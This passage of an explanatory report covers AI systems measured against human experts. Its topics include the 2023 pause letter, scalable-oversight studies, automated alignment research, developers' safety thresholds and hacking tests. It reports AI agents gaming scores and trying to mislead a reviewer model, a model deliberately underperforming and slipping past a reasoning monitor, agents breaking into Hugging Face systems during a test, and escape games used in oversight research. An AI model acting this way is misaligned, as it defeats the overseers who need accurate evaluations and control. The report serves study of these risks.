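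In the Microsoft study, models that did very well on exams also did very well when they had to gather information for themselves. This is strong evidence that exam success indicates something about what a model can do elsewhere. It does not show how the models would affect patients' health. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* called for standard tests that reflect the complexity of clinical work before hospitals use such systems, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their normal care.

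### The March 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 letter on AI research, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, before any of this medical evidence existed. The letter called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

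The letter states that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A footnote cites OpenAI's report with the exam table and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had used an early version of GPT-4. They tested it mainly on tasks they had made up, such as explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, because they had to assume that it had seen the standard benchmarks in training.

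The letter's phrase "human-competitive" is vague, and the letter does not specify which humans it means. Martínez's corrections barely weaken the claim, because a model at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates still competes with people on the bar exam. But an exam score alone cannot support the letter's larger concern about whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

OpenAI's report contained more direct evidence from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. This was reassuring about GPT-4, but the letter was about its successors. Its main argument for a pause was that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. That argument depends on the pace of progress and the state of safety research, and the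 jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 supports the part about pace.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, did not sign the letter, but on May 1, 2023, he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

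Hinton gave several reasons in interviews that month, and exam scores were not among them. One was that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though the largest language models had at most about one trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the models might have a better learning method than the brain. This was reasonable to suspect but not proven, because the models had also trained on vastly more text than anyone could read.

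Another reason was that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights. Ten thousand copies could all acquire what any one of them had learned, whereas people can share knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing. This advantage comes from how digital networks work and doesn't depend on GPT-4's exam results. Hinton also told *Wired* that he had been struck that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny.

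He had separate reasons for thinking AI was dangerous. He expected people to misuse it. He also thought that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would find that gaining more control helped with almost all of them, much as Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence*.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, explained in April 2023 why he had signed the letter. He wrote that the newest systems could pass the Turing test, meaning that people could mistake them for a human in conversation. He added that progress had been unexpectedly fast and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. He worried that people would use such systems to manipulate voters, and he thought nobody could rule out the development of autonomous systems whose goals conflicted with human ones. In July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades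 or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

Bengio's observation was also an informal comparison with people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later tested it with five-minute text conversations, in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people 67% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore often fool someone briefly, as Bengio had said, though judges still took it for a machine more often than they did real people.

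### The extinction statement and the critics

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no exam scores or other evidence, and no call for a pause. This made it easy for people with different reasons to sign but gave readers no argument to assess. Calls in 2025 and 2026 were more specific.

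Critics were already replying in March. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that exam scores were the wrong way to judge how AI would affect professions, and suggested studying how professionals used AI in their work. They also argued that the open letter exaggerated speculative dangers and drew attention away from present ones, such as people relying on inaccurate tools.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of language models, also objected to talk of powerful "digital minds". They wanted regulation to address harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Their argument for regulating current systems is strong, but it does not show that future risks are small, and governments could act on both.

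LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the forecast itself. He wrote that it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe until someone had a basic design for even dog-level AI. He held that language models lacked the understanding of the physical world that animals have, which was a serious objection to treating a bar exam pass as general intelligence. But his view was a poor predictor of how capable such models could become at professional work, as the 2026 diagnosis results show.

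Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that the company was not yet training GPT-5. No leading lab announced a six-month pause.

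## Checking the work of systems that outperform their judges

The 2023 open letter warned of AI systems that nobody could reliably control. The main argument linking that danger to high ability concerns supervision, because people train and correct AI systems by judging their work.

### The supervision argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding work that people approve of, or that a second model expects people to approve of.
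2. Once a system is better at a task than its judges, they cannot reliably tell good work from work that only looks good.
3. Some faulty work will therefore win more approval than sound work.
4. Training will make such faults more common, and the judges will not notice.
5. Some of these faults could do serious harm before anything else reveals them.

Suppose a model writes accounting software and reviewers choose between two versions. Both sometimes round payments wrongly, but only one comes with a note about the error. Reviewers who cannot find the error themselves will probably prefer the version without the note, and training on their choices will teach the model to leave such notes out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a larger case, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

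The claim about training holds for chatbots, whose developers rely heavily on people's ratings, but not for tasks that a computer can score, such as Go and much of mathematics and programming.

The most doubtful claim is that people cannot judge work better than their own. A diner who cannot cook can tell that a meal is burnt, though not that the chicken carries salmonella. Norbert Wiener feared that people would understand a machine's decisions too late, but if the claim is true, they might never understand them.

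If judges make mistakes, training is likely to produce systems that exploit them, as the Go attacker exploited KataGo's weaknesses. The danger from the resulting faults depends on the work the system does.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this problem before AI systems outperformed the best experts. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Cotra called this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

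In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version, using an answer key instead of specialists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, the test of 57 subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

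People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. They could therefore use a model that knew more than they did and still catch some of its mistakes.

The experiment was small, with five people and 100 questions for each task. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person per task who did too well without help. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% and the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, the excluded person scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. Leaving them out made sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62% and 57%, so the benefit of assistance depends on who receives it.

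The model's mistakes were also easier to spot than the ones the supervision argument describes. Nobody had trained it to win these participants' approval, so it had not learned which wrong answers they would believe.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their experiment had four steps:

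1. They trained a weak model on correct answers to a task.
2. The weak model labelled new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a stronger model on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called this score the strong ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the difference between the weak model and the ceiling the student had made up:

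performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 84%. The performance gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (84 − 60), or 50%. If the strong model copied all of the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, it would recover 0%.

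On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the training rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to answers it was confident about, even when the teacher disagreed.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it learned a great deal in earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do, and scattered mistakes in them are harder to learn than the correct pattern. But if the teacher always makes the same kind of mistake, the student can learn that too.

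The results were worse on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. With the weakest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap. They recovered over 40% in some cases when teacher and student were close in ability. But for any given teacher, stronger students recovered less, which is the opposite of what people would need to supervise systems far above their own level.

Burns and colleagues also tested the method on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their models, so this was the task closest to actual supervision. The student models typically recovered only about 10% of the gap.

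Small models are an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors, and using them could make the problem look easier or harder than it is. A future model may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it has been trained on so much human writing. But human supervisors can also investigate, argue and run experiments, while the small models only supplied labels.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

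In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated supervision as a contest between an overseer and a more capable model trying to defeat it. Language models played both sides in four games. The team used the results to give each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and compared these with a rating of its general ability.

They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

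| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify a player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so its figure is not as much better than the others as it looks. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. They did not hide their faults better, and overseers noticed the working ones about as often as before.

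Engels and colleagues also calculated when it helps to oversee a strong model through a chain of intermediate ones. Suppose the task favors overseers, giving them a 600-point lead over opponents of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the opponent is 800 points more capable, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer has a 400-point lead and a 91% chance of success, so all four steps succeed about 68% of the time.

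The chain helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage. It also requires that a model that passes one check be an honest overseer in the next, and that failures at different steps be independent. Those failures would not be independent if the whole chain shared a blind spot. The estimates in the table already use the best number of steps for each game, so chains are not enough for the overseer to succeed in three of the four.

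These percentages are rough guides at best. The models were instructed to play roles, and the escapes happened only in a story generated by another model. The general ability rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer, so it partly measures how well a model wins approval. The direction of the results is more believable than the exact figures, and it supports the claim that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

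### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Judges may be able to improve by learning from the system they are judging. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any human.

The team searched AlphaZero's internal activity for chess concepts, meaning patterns that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. The team kept the concepts that it could teach to another network and that human games did not already contain, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

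Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, but if each had been equally likely to do better or worse, this would have happened by luck one time in 16. Practice with unusual positions may also account for some of the gain.

The study is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge. It does not show how much they can learn, because Schut and colleagues chose teachable concepts. The players also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, whose results had already proved its strength. People learning from a system whose work they could not otherwise test might also learn its mistakes.

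### When checking is easier than producing

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. This is the best reply to the supervision argument, because a system can be much better than its judges and they can still check its work.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. A program such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. The checker does not need to be intelligent, and it does not matter whether a mathematician or an untrusted model wrote the proof. People can therefore rely on theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 without being able to find the proofs themselves.

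People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a correct proof that a program never sends a payment twice would not show that it sends payments to the right person. However, a short statement is usually much easier to check than a long proof.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A program's tests cover only some of the inputs it will receive, and nobody can write down a complete rule for good medical advice or a worthwhile research plan. The reply's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the important work people can put into a form a computer can check.

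### AI systems as alignment researchers

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a useful test of this. Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of this research. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI systems do it much better when a benchmark can measure success.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, flattering agreement with users, and giving in to tricks that get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results.

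The score for each benchmark, which resembles Burns's measure, is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. The team combined the scores for each fault with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

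The agents had two advantages. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, which was a serious handicap because a single unimproved benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea earned a valid score above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. The experiment therefore does not show that the agents had better ideas than researchers who could also experiment.

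The results show that the agents' methods worked. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also tried to exploit the scoring, and Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The count includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, while the supervision argument is about faults that nobody detects.

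In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a practical example of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 scored only two points lower than Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability (156 versus 158).

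*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to decide what is worth studying, a part of alignment research that has no such benchmark. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time.

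The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, that is just under two standard errors above chance. It was also the best of 19 models, which makes a lucky result more likely. The other 18 were no better than chance within the margin of error. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

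The human judgments were shaky too. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. But more time might not have settled every disagreement, because many were about how future AI systems would behave or how to weigh a proposal's importance against its chances of success.

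*TASTE* also cannot show that a model has better judgment than the researchers, because a model that correctly preferred a proposal they had underrated would lose a point. Scoring each choice by how the experiments turned out would avoid this problem, but only for proposals that someone had carried out.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why weak human judgment could be dangerous even if the AI systems doing alignment research are not trying to deceive anyone. The research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Errors in them could pass both human and AI reviewers, and developers would then release a system in the false belief that it was safe. This is worse than an obvious failure, after which developers would at least know to stop.

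The low agreement in *TASTE* supports the claim that people find such work hard to judge, but not that they all err in the same direction. Random errors would largely cancel out if enough researchers voted, but an error most of them shared would remain however many voted. A system trained on their approval could learn to repeat that error.

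## Expert-level test scores as triggers for safeguards, 2023–2026

Since 2023, developers have relied partly on comparisons with human experts to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. They cannot wait for better methods of supervision before making this decision. If a model outscores most virologists on a virology test, for example, its developer may have to block some conversations and guard the model more closely against theft.

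### How the frameworks work

Anthropic published the first set of rules of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with such policies. The three companies' rules have the same basic structure:

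1. A *capability threshold* describes an ability that could do severe harm.
2. Tests indicate whether a model is close to having that ability.
3. Once the developer can no longer rule out that the model has it, stricter safeguards apply.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a similar threshold for helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Both companies set a higher threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapon.

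Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked" levels.

The biology thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help. They do not include test scores, so someone has to decide which score should cause concern, using human experts as a guide.

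### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Virologists who had a PhD or were studying for one wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones to get it right. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

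Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. Jasper Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, report that these experts could search the internet and answered questions in their own specialties. This makes them a more demanding baseline than bar exam candidates, who have neither advantage.

The experts' low average partly reflects the strict scoring, which counts a question as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get only 26% (0.8⁶) of six-statement questions right. The score therefore does not mean that experts are wrong about most of what they see in the laboratory.

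OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of experts as its warning level. SecureBio reported that the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rounds to 31%. Only about eight of the 36 virologists scored higher than that, so a slightly different group could have changed the level by several points. That uncertainty hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because it scored 55.8%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points.

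OpenAI compares its models with experts on three other biology tests. The warning level is again the 80th percentile on two of them. On the test of hands-on knowledge, it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Experts | Warning level | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
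| Hands-on knowledge | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a model may know an answer it refuses to give. This score is therefore an upper limit on what the model knows. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 54 if its 16 refusals count as correct. It would have reached the warning level if it knew the answers to at least ten of the questions it refused.

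SecureBio instead leaves out questions the model refuses to answer. It scored an earlier version of Astra at 57.8% on the virology test. All three methods put Astra far above the experts on that test, but the choice of method could easily matter for a model that scored closer to the experts.

OpenAI counts Astra as above the warning level on three of the four tests, and treats it as High in biology. For the Critical level, OpenAI asks models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below all four warning levels for Critical. OpenAI set three of these levels with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls all four preliminary. People have not taken the Critical tests, so the levels reflect what specialists think would be worrying. That is a weaker basis than a measured human score, though it may be the only one available for tasks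 that no person can do well unaided.

### The 2025 decisions

Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include tighter security against theft of the model and *classifiers*, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model passed the biology threshold, as it had done for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 did pass.

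OpenAI reached a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI said that it was treating the system as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had been preparing for this since at least June, when, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it first set out the safeguards it was strengthening.

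The companies used test scores as one piece of evidence in a broader judgment, so beating the experts did not automatically trigger safeguards. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the virology test under SecureBio's rules, about twice the experts' average, but OpenAI had released it in April 2025 without treating it as High.

### Trials with novices

The thresholds concern whether a model helps novices, so the most direct evidence would come from testing novices. In a trial that Anthropic reported alongside Claude Opus 4, participants wrote plans for obtaining biological weapons, and graders scored the plans. Participants using the model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The trial was small and both averages had wide margins of error, but it measured how much the model helps people more directly than a test the model takes alone.

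People with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

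OpenAI tests laboratory knowledge because it suspects that learning practical skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The Active Site result suggests that a model's ability to answer questions about those skills is different from its ability to teach them to a beginner. The Oxford trial of medical advice had found a similar gap.

Laboratory trials are also slow. In a February post about its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported an extensive trial with ambiguous results, and that more powerful models come out before such studies finish. A question-based test takes hours and can be run on every new model, so companies rely on it even though it measures the danger less directly.

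### What a pass or a fail can still show

Critics of these triggers argue that a high score shows knowledge, not danger, because causing a pandemic also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time. They are right about what a high score proves, but the frameworks use the tests mainly to show that a model is too weak to help. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to a novice in a laboratory.

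Using a test score to trigger safeguards depends on some models failing the test. Suppose that a developer sees a 20% chance that a new model could really help novices, and that any such model would pass. If 30% of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance to 45% and a fail lowers it to zero. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance only to 21%. A fail would still lower it to zero, but almost no new model would fail.

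Anthropic calls its position on biological risk a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

Low scores have also become less reassuring. Astra fell short of the experts on published lab procedures but beat them on unpublished ones, and OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. Astra did this only because it was instructed to, but the experiment shows that a poor score would not by itself prove that a model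 lacks the ability.

Applying safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out is still a reasonable rule if the burden is small compared with the possible harm. Anthropic reports that ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost. It also found that the same uncertain evidence is much less persuasive when a company asks its competitors or a government to act.

### What readers learn about the experts

Outsiders can judge a comparison with experts only if the developer describes it. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 specialists from governments, companies and elsewhere, developers should describe the human baseline or explain why they did not test people. They should also publish a sample question and state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The standard grades the reporting, not the test itself, so a company could fully meet it with a poor test.

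*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared it with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used a version of the virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' score, while Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models.

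The Gemini report therefore showed that the model had improved, but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is flawed for the virology test, because the experts had to find all the true statements, while Gemini only had to pick one correct answer from a list.

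The answer format also affected how much progress OpenAI's models appeared to have made in virology. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. In the harder one, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

Of 23 items that Reed and colleagues scored, at least one company fully met eight and partly met another eight, but no company met the other seven. For example, none published a sample question or specified which results would prove its conclusions wrong. The companies' reports were among the most detailed of the time, and the companies wrote them before the standard existed.

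OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra gives the number of experts for three of the four tests in the table above. It does not say how much time the experts had or what they could look up, although both could change the warning level considerably.

### Hacking tests

Developers cannot let a model attempt the harmful act in biology, but hacking tests can come closer, because a model can attack real software on an isolated computer and a program can check whether the attack worked. Hacking tests therefore measure the dangerous ability better than an exam does, and they remove much of the need for a human baseline.

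OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for hacking by what a model can do, rather than by comparing its scores with people's. A model reaches the threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

By mid-2026, the public hacking tests were nearly useless for comparing the best models. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reported that the security company Armadin had built AI agents that beat every public benchmark within four weeks. Its co-founder David Slater had already called those benchmarks "totally saturated" in late 2025. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for its High threshold because they were also saturated.

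On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. It confirmed this on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it had placed there. The evidence came in three forms:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a program that runs code from websites. The score combines a model's progress over five attempts at each flaw, so it does not mean that Astra succeeded every time.
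- **A newer version of the benchmark.** OpenAI suspected contamination, because the flaws were public and Astra had solved one task by recalling a different flaw from the one it was given. The company therefore built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.
- **Tests by specialists.** Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

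The specialists' tests are the strongest evidence because they closely match the threshold's description and Astra could not have memorized flaws that nobody knew about. The perfect benchmark score adds little. But the tests covered only two targets, a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge that Astra could do the same to "many" systems.

### How OpenAI and governments responded

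OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra before releasing it. It required monitoring whenever the model used software tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and stopped work that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

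OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but the test scores were not the main reason. The pause followed an incident earlier in the summer in which OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The break-in led to a faster and more disruptive response than any benchmark result had.

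Constantin reported in July that US federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Secret questions would reduce contamination but would also prevent outside researchers from checking the results. California, New York and the European Union had instead adopted rules requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model skilled at hacking could require OpenAI's strictest safeguards without reaching any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic can still choose to restrict such a model.

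### Anthropic's 2026 revision

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, and its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

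Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a leader of the revision adds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

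The argument about competitors is plausible, but the exceptions based on it weaken the original idea of a trigger. If a company promises to stop at a threshold, outsiders can hold it to that promise. With the new exceptions, outsiders also have to know how far ahead the company is and how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information itself.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the best tests changed too often. Its policy now calls for an overall argument that the risk is low. This avoids relying on a saturated test, but gives the company more room to interpret inconvenient results.

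The threshold for automated AI research requires the most judgment. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a ninefold yearly gain from computing power and better methods combined. Doubling the rate would produce two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

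No benchmark measures either condition directly. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company began publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, so it would not rely on those assessments alone.

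Who assesses a model matters more when the assessment is subjective, and the people deciding whether a model has passed a threshold mostly work for the company that wants to release it. Anthropic must have outsiders review its risk reports only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. A critique of Google DeepMind's rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the rules rely on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

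## Olympiad medals, general tests and solved open problems, 2025–2026

In July 2025, AI systems matched gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Over the next sixteen months, models made rapid progress on tests that researchers had designed to be hard for AI. By the end of November 2026, mathematicians and companies had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and several other theorems that people had been trying to prove for decades.

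### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the strongest school students from more than 100 countries. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write out full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced in July 2025 that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. This was the minimum score for a gold medal, which about 11% of the 630 contestants won. More than twenty students scored higher. Neither model solved the sixth problem, though a few students did.

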